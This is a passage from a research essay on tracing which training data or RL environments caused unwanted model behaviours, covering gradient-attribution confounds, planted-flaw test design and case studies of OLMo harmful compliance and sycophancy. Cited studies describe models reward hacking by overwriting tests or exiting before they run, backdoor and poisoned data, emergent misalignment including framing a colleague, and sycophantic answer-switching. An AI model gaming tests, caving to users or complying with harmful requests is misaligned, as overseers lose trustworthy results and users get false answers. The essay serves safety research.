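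Small gradients caused the methods that Hammoudeh and Lowd tested to miss the poison, while large gradients made it easy to find in BehaviorTrace. Renormalization should help with both problems because it removes size from the score, but in BehaviorTrace the cosine and the inner product had the same precision to three decimals on every seed. This is probably because many later steps had no gradient at all, and dividing by length still leaves them distinguishable from steps that trained the model. A method that normalizes its gradients therefore still needs to beat a ranking by gradient size. Normalizing can also discard real information, since *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* stresses that gradient size has a significant effect on training.

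### One score for a whole training step

Within the first 200 steps, every method was within about 0.03 of chance on all three seeds. On seed 0, for example, the cosine reached 0.473, gradient size 0.466 and a random order 0.475, compared with 0.472 expected by chance.

This was almost inevitable, because all 16 rollouts in a step shared one score and only about half of them had earned the bonus. The precision of about 0.40 in the full test came from distinguishing steps that trained the model from steps that did not. Picking rollouts at random from the first 200 steps would have given a precision of about 0.47 on seed 0, higher than that of any of the methods.

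Even a perfect method could have reached only 0.582 on that seed, by choosing the steps in which slightly more than half of the rollouts happened to earn the bonus. Within the first 200 steps, this ceiling was only 0.11 above chance. The tester should calculate both values before setting a pass mark, because every method would have failed a mark of 0.60.

### How fluency can stand in for the behavior

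Separating the rollouts in a step requires a gradient for each one, computed from its text. BehaviorTrace's training logs contained only hashes of the text (short codes that can't be turned back into the original), so Nautiyal generated new groups of responses from the model saved at step 100. The second test measured how often a method ranked a response containing "QZXBT" above one without it from the same group. This measure is called within-group AUROC, and random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

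By step 100, the models used the word in 82% to 93% of these responses, so they gave a low probability to responses without it. A method can therefore find the word just by ranking responses by fluency, the average log-probability of their tokens. On seed 2, fluency scored 0.724 and gradient size 0.721, while the two targeted methods scored 0.669 and 0.652. In earlier samples from the other two seeds, fluency scored between 0.78 and 0.80, and the gradient methods between about 0.49 and 0.73. Fluency did worst on seed 2, where the model used the word least often, which fits this explanation.

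The study controlled for fluency in three ways:

- It fitted a straight line that predicted each method's scores from fluency within a group, and tested only what the line left unexplained.
- It compared pairs of responses with similar fluency. This is more direct but discards most of the data, leaving 136 of the 882 pairs on seed 2 and fewer than 100 on each of the other seeds.
- It built the target from two written sentences that were identical except that one contained "QZXBT" and the other a neutral word. Subtracting one gradient from the other cancels most of what the sentences share, including their fluency.

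The straight line could miss a curved relationship, so some effect of fluency may remain.

### Gradients without the relevant parameters

A full gradient for this model has about 1.5 billion entries, too many to save for every step or rollout. The first version of BehaviorTrace kept only the first 65,536. These covered about 43 rows of the table that stores a vector for each token, and the planted word's row was not among them. Scores from those gradients could not count for or against any method, because the gradients omitted the parameters that mattered most.

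The corrected version uses a CountSketch, which assigns every parameter j at random to one of 65,536 buckets h(j), with a random sign σ(j), and adds up the contents of each bucket b:

$$s_b(g) = \sum_{j:\,h(j)=b} \sigma(j)\,g_j$$

Entries that share a bucket interfere with one another, but their signs are random, so the interference cancels on average. The inner product of two sketches therefore approximates the inner product of the full gradients. The error in a cosine is about 1/√d for d buckets, or 0.004 here. With 128 buckets it would be about 0.09, comparable to the signals in the study.

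### Targets in the wrong context

Nautiyal also compared a target built by adding "QZXBT" to the start of a reply with one built from the word where it occurred in the model's own responses, often mid-sentence. The table gives the cosine between each target and the gradient of the word's tokens in new responses, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Seed | Word in real responses | Word added at the start |
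|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 (0.211 to 0.248) | −0.027 (−0.040 to −0.012) |
| 1 | 0.114 (0.104 to 0.124) | 0.002 (−0.006 to 0.011) |
| 2 | 0.295 (0.257 to 0.334) | −0.111 (−0.139 to −0.083) |

On seed 2, the artificial target pointed away from the behavior, so a method that used it could have ranked the relevant rollouts near the bottom. The target from real responses aligned with the word's gradient on all three seeds, with the lower limit above the preset threshold of 0.05 each time. This was the study's only positive result that held on every seed.

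The signal disappeared when the method used the gradient of the whole response, probably because the word is a small part of a long text. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) describes a similar problem with unsafe data, where common words such as "and" and "the" in a model's response add noise to the target. This may partly explain why LESS did so badly in DATE-LM when the targets were the model's own responses.

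Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, provide independent support from supervised training. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, and used attribution methods to find the documents that taught each fact. In one setting, each fact had 50 documents and an equal number of decoys worded like the test questions. A plain inner product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, and changing the loss as well raised it to 100%.

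The new loss corrects the low-loss penalty for single tokens. If the model gives a token the probability p, then:

$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The ordinary gradient on the left shrinks toward zero as p, the model's probability for the token, approaches 1. At p = 0.99, it is 1% as large as the log-odds gradient that Yu and colleagues used instead. This correction needs care in reinforcement learning, because the factor 1 − p that it removes is part of the actual update. A rollout changes the model little if the model already expects its key tokens, so the corrected score might be better at finding rollouts that contain a behavior than rollouts that trained the model to produce it.

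BehaviorTrace shows only that the gradients of the same word in similar contexts point in similar directions, not that this signal can pick out the rewarded rollouts. Some of the alignment may arise because the model uses the same vector to read and to write the word. For a behavior such as flattery, which may extend over a whole response, it is also unclear which tokens to use.

### Verdicts that change between seeds and samples

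After the corrections for fluency, neither the gradient's direction nor its size reliably identified responses containing the word. In the table, "direction" means the cosine with the target built from two sentences, a version of GAS. The "second samples" are new responses from the same saved models.

| Seed | Direction | Direction, second sample | Gradient size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.446 | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) |
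| 1 | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.526 | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) |
| 2 | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) | – | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |

Anyone who ran only one seed would have concluded either that only gradient size works (seed 0) or that only direction does (seed 1). Nautiyal had decided in advance that direction must clearly beat both chance and gradient size, with a confidence interval no wider than 0.15. No seed met that standard. Seed 1 came closest, with an interval 0.152 wide, but the second sample from the same model scored 0.526, and its interval included chance.

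Ordinary sampling could have produced that reversal. If both samples from seed 1 had about the same uncertainty, their scores differ by roughly 1.8 standard errors, so one sample was too small to settle the question. The difference in gradient size between seeds 0 and 1 is about 3.5 standard errors, which is harder to explain by sampling, but it shrank in the second samples, to 0.667 against 0.581. Nautiyal concludes that two samples per model are too few to separate the effect of new responses from the effect of a new training run.

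The true effects of training data also vary between runs. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) removed single images from small training sets, retrained from ten different sets of starting weights, and tested whether each removal's effect was larger than the noise. The average p-value was 0.33 on 150 handwritten digits and 0.69 on 500 CIFAR-10 images, so for most pairs of training and test images there was little for a method to predict. When the starting weights were fixed and only the order of the data changed, the averages fell to 0.025 and 0.49. Reinforcement learning on a language model usually starts from fixed weights too, but each run generates its own rollouts, which adds another source of chance.

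One response is to use the variation in the score. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, measure the gradient similarity between a target and batches of data throughout training, both with and without the suspect example. Their score depends on how easily the two sets of similarities can be told apart, so it can detect an example that matters at only a few points in training. They planted 50 biased instructions about Joe Biden in instruction data and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on it. Over three runs, f-INE placed an average of more than 60% of the planted instructions in the top fifth of its ranking, compared with 44% for LESS. Its scores also varied 64% less from run to run. The test used supervised training, where every run uses the same examples.

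### How much a one-word test can show

BehaviorTrace comes from one author and covers one small model, one algorithm and one planted word. This clear case shows that gradient size can be mistaken for successful attribution, which is enough to justify checking for it, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The explanation also depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so gradient size might behave differently under PPO.

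A more serious limit is that the second test used new responses. The model never trained on them, so it cannot have learned from them. The test therefore measures whether a method recognizes responses that contain the word, not whether it finds the rollouts the model learned it from. It also covered only one of the three gradient methods, at one checkpoint. The first test used real training steps but left the methods almost no room to succeed within the period that mattered. BehaviorTrace is therefore stronger evidence about how these tests can mislead than about whether gradient attribution works in reinforcement learning.

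### The same controls for whole environments

Environments have an advantage over rollouts here. Each run generates its own rollouts, so nobody can average one rollout's score over several seeds. The same environments, however, appear in every run, so a tester can compare their scores directly. The controls then become a procedure with six steps:

1. Check the records. Every run should have started fresh, and every environment should have supplied the expected number of rollouts. To test the compression, the tester can compute full gradients for a few rollouts from each environment and compare their inner products with those of the saved versions. A format that saves only some layers might capture what one environment teaches and miss another.

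2. Calculate the ceiling. If the developer saved one gradient per step, the tester can score each step by its true share of planted rollouts, average those scores for each environment, and measure recall at the review budget. If every batch contains the same number of rollouts from each environment, all environments tie and no method can beat chance. If the mixture varies from step to step, the plants will have higher averages, so step scores might separate environments even though they can't separate rollouts.

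3. Rank the environments by gradient size, without a target. This matters even if every environment supplies the same number of rollouts, as Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, found when they trained models on mixed tasks with GRPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient length on coding tasks was up to 15 times that on mathematics problems, yet reward on the coding tasks rose among the least. In a mixture of three mathematics tasks, easy arithmetic had squared lengths up to 33 times those of the others. If all the plants are coding environments and most clean ones are mathematics, size alone could put the plants first. The comparison should therefore include clean environments of the same type. Response length is another useful baseline, because *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) finds that shorter responses tend to have larger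 gradients, although Wu and colleagues saw no consistent relationship between tasks.

4. Rank the environments by fluency, using the average log-probability of their rollouts. Here the label is "planted", not "contains the behavior", so fluency will help only if the plants' rollouts are unusually predictable or unpredictable. That could easily happen once they all contain the same hack. The tester can then remove the part of each environment's score that fluency predicts, or compare each plant with a clean environment of similar fluency. With only five plants, both corrections will be rough, so it is better to take the scores from checkpoints where the model still hacks only some of the time.

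5. Build the target from real responses and vary its format. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats and compared the gradients. Different benchmarks in the same format had a cosine of about 0.4, after a correction for noise, while the same benchmark in different types of format had a cosine near zero. These were supervised gradients, but the risk is similar if the target is a block of code and only the plants produce code. The mixture should include clean environments with the plants' answer format, and the tester should repeat the ranking with a target in another format. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes a partial correction, which gives less weight to the parts of the gradient that a task's examples share, such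 as those from a common template.

6. Repeat everything with new seeds and new target responses. In each run, the tester should subtract the recall of the best simple baseline from the method's own recall. If a method finds four of five plants but ranking by gradient size also finds four, the method has added nothing in that run. As with hacking rates, the tester should list each run's result alongside the average. In small regression experiments, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found training examples whose removal greatly changed the spread of results between runs but had only a modest effect on the average.

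## How closely planted environments resemble accidental ones

Passing these controls shows that a method can find the kind of flaw the tester planted. Accidental flaws may be harder to find, because testers choose flaws that the model will learn and that a script can check. If planted flaws are easier to trace than accidental ones, high recall on these tests will mislead a developer who relies on the method after an ordinary training run.

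### Six ways a plant can be too easy

The table lists six properties on which plants and accidents can differ, and the methods that benefit when the plant is easy.

| Property | Easy plant | Accidental flaw | Methods that benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface marker | Every hack contains the same word or function name | The hacks have no string in common | Text search, gradient methods that score single tokens |
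| Concentration | Every task in the environment has the flaw | One task in twenty has it | Methods that average rollout scores over an environment |
| Strength of reward | The bonus outweighs everything else | A judge's scores lean slightly one way | Ranking by gradient size, any method that samples few rollouts |
| Resemblance | The environment rewards the behavior itself | The environment rewards something else, and the behavior follows | Text search, language-model judges, activation-based ranking |
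| Number of environments | One environment is responsible | Many contribute a little each | Leave-out retraining, one environment at a time |
| Tester's knowledge | The tester knows exactly what to look for | A user reports a vague symptom | Every method that needs a target or a search term |

The effect of reward strength takes some arithmetic, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. Suppose a judge's ordinary scores have a standard deviation of s. Half of the rollouts contain some feature unrelated to their quality, and the judge gives those rollouts a bonus α. In a large group, the average advantage of rollouts with the feature exceeds that of the others by:

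$$\text{gap} = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{s^2+\alpha^2/4}}$$

If α is ten times s, the gap is 1.96, close to its maximum of 2. If α is a tenth of s, the gap is 0.10. At that ratio, someone who already suspected the right feature would need about 1,600 rollouts to detect the reward's bias toward it at two standard errors, compared with 16 if α equaled s. The weak bias can still change the model, because training applies it over a very large number of rollouts.

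In a planted test, the tester usually knows before training which behavior the attribution method should trace, an advantage that a developer with an accidental environment may lack. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misbehave in unrelated settings. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict this. A developer with the same expectations would not have measured the misbehavior, and so would have had no target to give an attribution method.

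### The same methods in a different order

Evidence from supervised training shows that the choice of what to plant can determine which method looks best. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* introduces RepT, which represents each training example by two vectors: the model's activation at the last prompt token, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first response token. RepT ranks an example highly if its vectors point in nearly the same direction as the target's.

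The paper tests RepT on three models with seven or eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data mixed with one kind of planted data at a time. The table gives the average top-ten precision across the three models for RepT and two gradient methods.

| Ranking | Harmful answers | Backdoor | Wrong chemical symbol for silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
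| Influence functions | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.88 |
| LESS | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

A tester's choice between LESS and influence functions would have depended on what they planted. LESS did far better at finding harmful answers, while influence functions did better at finding the chemical error. Dataset size may also explain part of this difference, since the chemical test used 1,000 training examples and the other two tests used 5,000, and the paper suggests that influence functions are more stable on small datasets.

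In the backdoor test, 5% of the prompts began with the letters "TY" and had responses with a changed sentiment. No gradient method exceeded a precision of 0.25 on any of the three models, which the paper attributes to the similarity between clean and poisoned examples. RepT may have scored perfectly because every poisoned prompt and every target contained "TY", which the activation at the end of the prompt could record. A text search for "TY" would probably have done as well, but the comparison did not include one.

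Attribution accuracy can also change when only the target changes. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) continued the training of nine language models on 3,537 encyclopedia articles they had written about things that do not exist, then asked each model questions and tried to trace its answers to the right article. A trained ranking model put a correct source in its top ten for 77% of plain questions but 18% of indirect ones, which required several steps and shared fewer words with the article. The best of eleven text-retrieval baselines fell from 56% to 12%, and SteerFuse, a method that combines text retrieval with activations, fell from 69% to 15%.

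The models and articles were the same in every condition, so the extra difficulty came entirely from how the questions drew out the knowledge. Some of it may come from vague or wrong answers, which contain less evidence of their source. The ranking of the methods also changed, with SteerFuse beating the best text retrieval method by 13 points on plain questions but losing to it by 9 on questions where many content words were replaced with unrelated ones.

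Neither study used reinforcement learning. The planted data were supervised examples in RepT and documents in *DataDignity*, so the results are weak evidence of how well any of these methods would find an environment. The reversals are still a reason not to choose a method based on its results with only one kind of planted data.

### Traces of narrow training

A model that learned its behavior from a narrow dataset may also be unusually easy to analyze. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They ran each model and its original version on the same 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these averages into words and also added them to the model's activations while it generated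 text.

The web texts were unrelated to the training data, yet the results showed what the model had learned. For example, the differences for a model trained on false facts about baking translated into words about cooking. An AI agent that had this information and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the information identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

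Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example shares a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed the difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting their own training data, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary web text.

Adding 4,000 ordinary web texts to 40,000 documents about false facts considerably weakened the traces in three small models. When 40,000 web texts were added, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. But one of the models, Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well. Diluting a plant to make it realistic may therefore stop the model from learning it.

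These results matter most for methods that look for a direction in the model's activations, since narrow training makes that direction stronger than ordinary training does. Most experiments on planted hacks also train a model on one flawed environment at a time, so they may have the same weakness. This is uncertain because all 33 models learned from fixed text, not from rewards. A tester could check by running the same comparison on a model trained with planted environments. If an agent can name the planted flaw from activations on random web text, the mixture probably needs more ordinary environments.

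Diluting a plant with clean data hides it mainly from someone who has only the model. An attribution method also has the training data and a target, and RepT found nearly all of its poisoned examples though they made up only 5% of the mixture. So dilution alone doesn't make a plant hard to trace if each poisoned example still carries an obvious marker.

### Causes that do not look like the behavior

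A realistic planted environment may need to teach the model something that the environment's tasks don't contain. In a mild case, the model reuses a trick from training on a different task. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four training games with planted loopholes and reports that the exploits models learned there carried over to new tasks.

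In emergent misalignment, the resulting behavior also differs in content from the behavior that was rewarded. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes reinforcement learning in which a grader rewarded inaccurate answers on narrow subjects. The models became misaligned more broadly, and the effect was stronger in models trained only to be helpful than in models with safety training. A reviewer who searched these environments for harmful intentions would find only wrong answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Jørgenvåg and colleagues in which misalignment arose from seemingly harmless rewards, so the cause may be even harder to see.

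Subliminal learning is the extreme case. One of the models that Minder and colleagues examined came from an experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which training on only number sequences gave the model a preference for cats. A text search of the training data would find no mention of cats, but the activation differences pointed clearly to them, so the agent identified the preference without asking the model any questions. Comparing models can show what changed even when the data look meaningless, but it doesn't show which examples were responsible.

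Subliminal learning is hard to copy directly in a reinforcement learning environment. The model picked up a preference by imitating number sequences, while in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own rollouts. A tester could put the sequences in the supervised warm-up, but then the cause would be outside the environments. Otherwise the preference would have to reach the model through a judge's scores, which contain much less information than text.

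A planted flaw whose effect appears elsewhere is also hard to confirm. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute gave models programming problems with three planted ways to pass the tests without solving the task, including exiting before the tests ran. When the prompt described the hacks but told the models not to use them, all four models learned to hack in most runs. When the hacks were described only in synthetic documents from earlier training, the two Olmo models learned to hack and the two GPT-OSS models did not, with two seeds each.

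The wider misalignment was much less consistent. In an evaluation of whether the model would frame a colleague, Olmo-7B did so 65% of the time on one seed and 39% on the other. Its misalignment rates on a set of open-ended questions were 2.5% and 3.5%. A control version trained without the hacks also became more misaligned, so the team could not clearly attribute the increase in the 65% run to hacking. In two of the four models, the synthetic documents had raised misalignment before reinforcement learning began. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that became frequent reward hackers without becoming more broadly misaligned.

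The institute's researchers suspect that their plants were too simple. With only three hacks, a model can memorize each one, while a large variety might force it to learn a general habit of seeking reward, which could affect its behavior elsewhere. They also list several ways their training was unrealistic. For example, they did not mix ordinary text in with the synthetic documents, and they skipped some of the usual stages of training. If they are right about variety, a tester who wants a plant to affect behavior elsewhere may need many different flaws, which also makes the cause less concentrated.

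An attribution method can also fail in the opposite way, by choosing data that look like the behavior but don't produce it. Vetter and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable ideas. They compared models trained on subtly harmful advice with models trained on good advice, and found features that the harmful training had amplified. When they artificially strengthened one of these features in Gemma 3 27B, related to requests for an "evil" assistant, the model gave misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The features that training had amplified most were not generally the ones with the strongest effects.

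Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each one activated the harmful features. Many of the top documents were about villains, manipulation and domination, so they looked like plausible causes. But when they trained models on 1,000 of these documents, lightly cleaned up and paired with suitable prompts, at most 4.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 17% to 35% after training on harmful advice. About a third of the answers in the 4.6% run were incoherent.

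| Training data for Gemma 3 27B | Misaligned answers (highest rate) | Incoherent answers in that run |
|---|---|---|
| Web documents that activated the feature | 4.6% | 32% |
| New question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from those documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Question-and-answer pairs based on random documents gave a misalignment rate of 4.0%, so the content of the selected documents did contribute. The experiment could not separate the effect of the question-and-answer format from the effect of using text written by a language model. It also used a single seed and a stand-in for the models' real training data, which is secret, so it cannot show which documents the models originally learned these ideas from.

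Training on the unedited documents strengthened the corresponding feature in 21 of 23 cases, but human-written documents never produced coherent misalignment. An activation-based ranking can therefore select data that move the model in the suspicious direction without causing the behavior. *Concept Influence* (2026) combines such directions with gradient-based influence to improve accuracy, but its results would also need to be checked by retraining. These findings suggest that a clean environment that asks for stories about villains and rewards them only for good writing would be a useful decoy in a test on environments.

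### From a rewarded word to a shared bias

A tester can use a series of plants that get progressively harder instead of looking for one perfectly realistic plant. The table gives one possible series for a mixture of 200 environments.

| Level | Plant | Behavior to explain | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One environment rewards the word "silver" | The word appears in ordinary writing | None |
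| 2 | One coding environment lets the model overwrite its tests | Test tampering on new tasks | The model can write the hack in many ways |
| 3 | The same flaw affects one task in twenty | Test tampering on new tasks | Most of the environment is sound |
| 4 | Five environments have five different loopholes | Cheating on a kind of task found in none of them | The flaws share no template |
| 5 | One environment rewards wrong medical answers | Dishonesty on other subjects | The cause and the behavior differ in content |
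| 6 | The judge used by 100 environments slightly favors confident answers | General overconfidence | The cause is weak and widespread |

A method's result is then the highest level at which it still beats text search and the other simple baselines, which is more informative than an average over all six levels. The levels change several properties at once, so a tester who wants to know why a method failed at level 5 should also try variants that change only one property. For example, rewarding wrong medical answers and then measuring wrong medical answers on new questions removes only the change of subject.

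Confirming the cause at the higher levels takes more training runs, because the effect may vary with the seed, as it did in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments.

One team should plant the flaws and another should trace them. In a blind test, the planting team trains the models, confirms the causes and keeps the answer key. The tracing team receives the training records and a description of the symptom as a user might report it, such as "the model seems too sure of itself", and must choose its own target. Some runs should contain no planted flaws, so that the tracing team has to decide from the evidence whether a small group of environments is responsible for the symptom, rather than assume that one is.

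The planting team should also hold back some types of plant until the tracing team has fixed its method. For example, the tracing team might develop its method on levels 1 to 3 and then apply it unchanged to the rest. *DataDignity* partly follows this approach. Li and colleagues chose the settings of their trained ranking model on plain questions and kept them for the altered ones, whereas they tuned SteerFuse separately for each kind of question. The trained model's results are therefore better evidence of how well a method works on kinds of questions it wasn't tuned for.

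### When there is no small answer to find

One objection to realistic plants is that their effect can be spread across many environments, as at level 6. If 100 of the 200 environments share the biased judge and each adds 0.3 percentage points to the rate of overconfident answers, the total effect is 30 points, but no small group of environments is responsible. A team that can inspect ten environments will find at most 10% of the plants, even with a perfect ranking, compared with 5% on average in a random order. If the effects add up, repairing all ten would lower the rate by only 3 points. A perfect method would look nearly useless when measured by recall at a budget on such a diffuse cause, and it would be unfair to count that against the method.

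The objection is correct about environments, but the cause may still be a part that many of them share, such as a biased judge. If the 200 environments use eight judges, the tester can add up the attribution scores for each judge and check whether the biased one ranks first. The same approach works for templates, suppliers or any other shared part. It only helps if someone thinks of grouping the environments that way, so the tracing team should choose the groups without knowing the answer. If the environments share nothing relevant, the correct conclusion is that the cause is diffuse. The LDS is then a better measure than recall because it tests whether the scores predict the effect of removing many environments together.

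Easy plants are still useful as a minimum test because they have a small, definite answer and take little compute to train. Failing one is more informative than passing it, since a method that cannot find an environment that rewards a single word is unlikely to find a weak bias spread over a hundred environments. But the minimum test should include several kinds of easy plant, because a method can fail on some and succeed on others. In the RepT comparison, the top ten examples chosen by influence functions were no better than a random choice for harmful answers and the backdoor, but nearly nine in ten of their top choices were correct for the plant involving a wrong chemical symbol.

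## What tracing found, and missed, in behaviors nobody planted

A few published investigations show how attribution works when the cause is accidental. Two of the best documented concern preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of ranked responses instead of reinforcement learning environments. A third concerns a reward that OpenAI used in reinforcement learning. The first two cases are easier to test by retraining than an environment would be, because preference pairs stay fixed during training, so their results may not carry over to environments.

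### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

OLMo 2 is a family of open models from AllenAI, which also released the training data and intermediate checkpoints. After supervised training, AllenAI used direct preference optimization (DPO) on a dataset of 378,341 examples. Each example is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted one more probable relative to the rejected one. A pool of 20 language models wrote the responses, GPT-4o graded them, and the highest-scoring response to each prompt became the accepted one.

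In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri found that DPO made OLMo 2 7B comply with some harmful requests if they came with a harmless formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. Before DPO, the model refused almost all such requests with or without the instruction. Afterwards, it gave harmful answers 7.63% of the time with the instruction and still rarely without it. The rate comes from 120 prompts with 100 responses each, scored by a language model that agreed with a human on about 91% of a sample.

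Xiao and Aranguri ranked all the pairs by three methods. The first was an activation probe. They ran a harmful and a harmless response to the same prompt through M₀, the model from before DPO, and subtracted the average activations of one from those of the other. The mean of this difference over 150 prompts that triggered the behavior is a direction v. A pair d with prompt p, accepted response r⁺ and rejected response r⁻ has a direction of its own, and its score is the cosine between the two:

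$$v_d = \bar a(p, r^+; M_0) - \bar a(p, r^-; M_0), \qquad \mathrm{score}(d) = \cos(v_d, v)$$

A high score means that preferring r⁺ to r⁻ pushes the model in about the same direction as preferring harmful answers to refusals.

The second method was LESS, which compares gradients. The researchers trained a small set of add-on parameters on a random 5% of the pairs, then computed the gradient of the DPO loss for every pair at several checkpoints and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. A pair ranks highly if its gradient resembles those of 150 target pairs in which the harmful response counts as the accepted one. The third method used a language model as a judge to rate the toxicity of both responses in a pair. The pair's score was the accepted response's rating minus the rejected one's. Ranking the whole dataset would cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the judge.

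They then removed the top-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO stage. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after each removal, compared with 7.63% for the original model.

| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| Activation probe | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |

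The best method depended on the removal budget. The judge did best with 3,000 removals, LESS with 12,000 and the probe with 30,000, so a developer who compared them at only one budget could easily choose the wrong method for another.

The LESS results are odd because the method's top 30,000 pairs include its top 12,000, yet removing the additional 18,000 raised the rate from 3.10% to 5.78%. This suggests that, on balance, those 18,000 pairs discouraged harmful answers. Xiao and Aranguri attribute this to gradient similarity becoming noisy further down the ranking, where the pairs have less in common with the targets.

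Some of these differences may be due to chance. The paper's confidence intervals, about 0.2 to 0.5 points either side, cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. As a rough estimate of the variation between runs, the rates for the original model and the three random removals have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The difference between two runs would therefore have a standard deviation of about 1 point. By that standard, the increase for LESS is probably real, but the probe's lead of 0.75 points over the judge at 30,000 removals could easily be noise, as could the leads of the judge and LESS over the next-best methods at the smaller budgets.

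Xiao and Aranguri also tried swapping the accepted and rejected responses in the top-ranked pairs instead of deleting them. Swapping the probe's top 30,000 pairs lowered the rate to 1.66%, but swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 4.96%, so the ranking explains only part of the drop. With 12,000 swaps, the probe's top pairs left a higher rate (6.33%) than random pairs did (5.16%).

### Why a drop after removal is not recall

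Nobody knows how many of the 378,341 pairs contributed to the behavior. A drop in harmful answers shows that the removal was useful, but not what share of the responsible pairs the method found.

How much a behavior drops when the pairs a method finds are removed depends on how the model responds to the remaining data as well as on the quality of the ranking. Suppose 10,000 pairs teach a behavior and a method finds 6,000 of them, a recall of 60%. If the remaining 4,000 are enough for the model to learn the behavior fully, removing the 6,000 changes nothing and the method looks useless. If the model needs at least 5,000 to learn it at all, the same removal eliminates the behavior and the method looks perfect.

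Removing the first 3,000 pairs the judge picked cut harmful answers by more than half, but removing the next 27,000 brought no further improvement. The retrained models' results are consistent with two explanations. The judge may have found nearly all the responsible pairs among the first 3,000, in which case the rest of the behavior came from something else. Or it may have missed thousands of responsible pairs whose responses don't look toxic.

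Many of the top-ranked pairs resembled the behavior. Xiao and Aranguri inspected them and found harmful requests where the accepted response complied and the rejected one refused. In one pair, the user asked for a medieval-sounding insult, and the accepted response supplied it. The cause was accidental, but it was visible in individual examples, which is why a toxicity judge could compete with the more elaborate methods.

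### Removing the data of whole source models

The dataset records which model wrote each response, so Xiao and Aranguri could also look for suspicious sources. They calculated what share of each model's accepted responses appeared in the 3,000 top-ranked pairs, then removed every pair containing a response from any of the four models with the highest shares. The best result came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with the 150 prompts' directions separately and keeps the highest cosine. Removing all pairs with responses from the four models selected this way reduced the rate to 1.17%, lower than any removal of individually ranked pairs did.

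But this removal was much larger. The four models had written 92,622 of the accepted responses, about a quarter of the total, and the removal also took out pairs where they had written only the rejected response. Xiao and Aranguri did not compare it with removing four random models, so some of the drop may come from training on less data. The evidence against each source was modest: for the most suspicious model, 1.44% of accepted responses were in the top 3,000, compared with an average of 0.79% for the whole dataset.

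The toxicity judge selected four entirely different models, and removing their data lowered the rate of harmful answers to 3.03%. The two removals lowered the rate by 6.5 and 4.6 points, which together exceed the original rate of 7.63%. This is possible because some pairs contain a response from each group of models, and because the effects of training data do not simply add up. A developer who blamed the first four models because removing their data caused such a large drop could have blamed the other four on similar grounds.

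### Sycophancy in OLMo 3

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied a behavior that left no such evidence in individual examples. They asked OLMo 3 7B 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% of the time after it. The later reinforcement learning stage barely changed the rate.

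The DPO dataset has about 260,000 pairs. In nearly half of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the accepted response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one, a design called delta learning. Roughly another half came from a pool of 23 models, with GPT-4.1 choosing which responses to accept and reject. The remaining 10,000 are multi-turn conversations, the only ones in which a user could object to an earlier answer. A search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact, and none of them rewarded giving in.

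The dataset as a whole did not reward agreement either. A language model judged that 5.9% of accepted responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user. When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, it was the accepted one 10.6% of the time. Someone checking the data for sycophancy would have expected training to reduce it.

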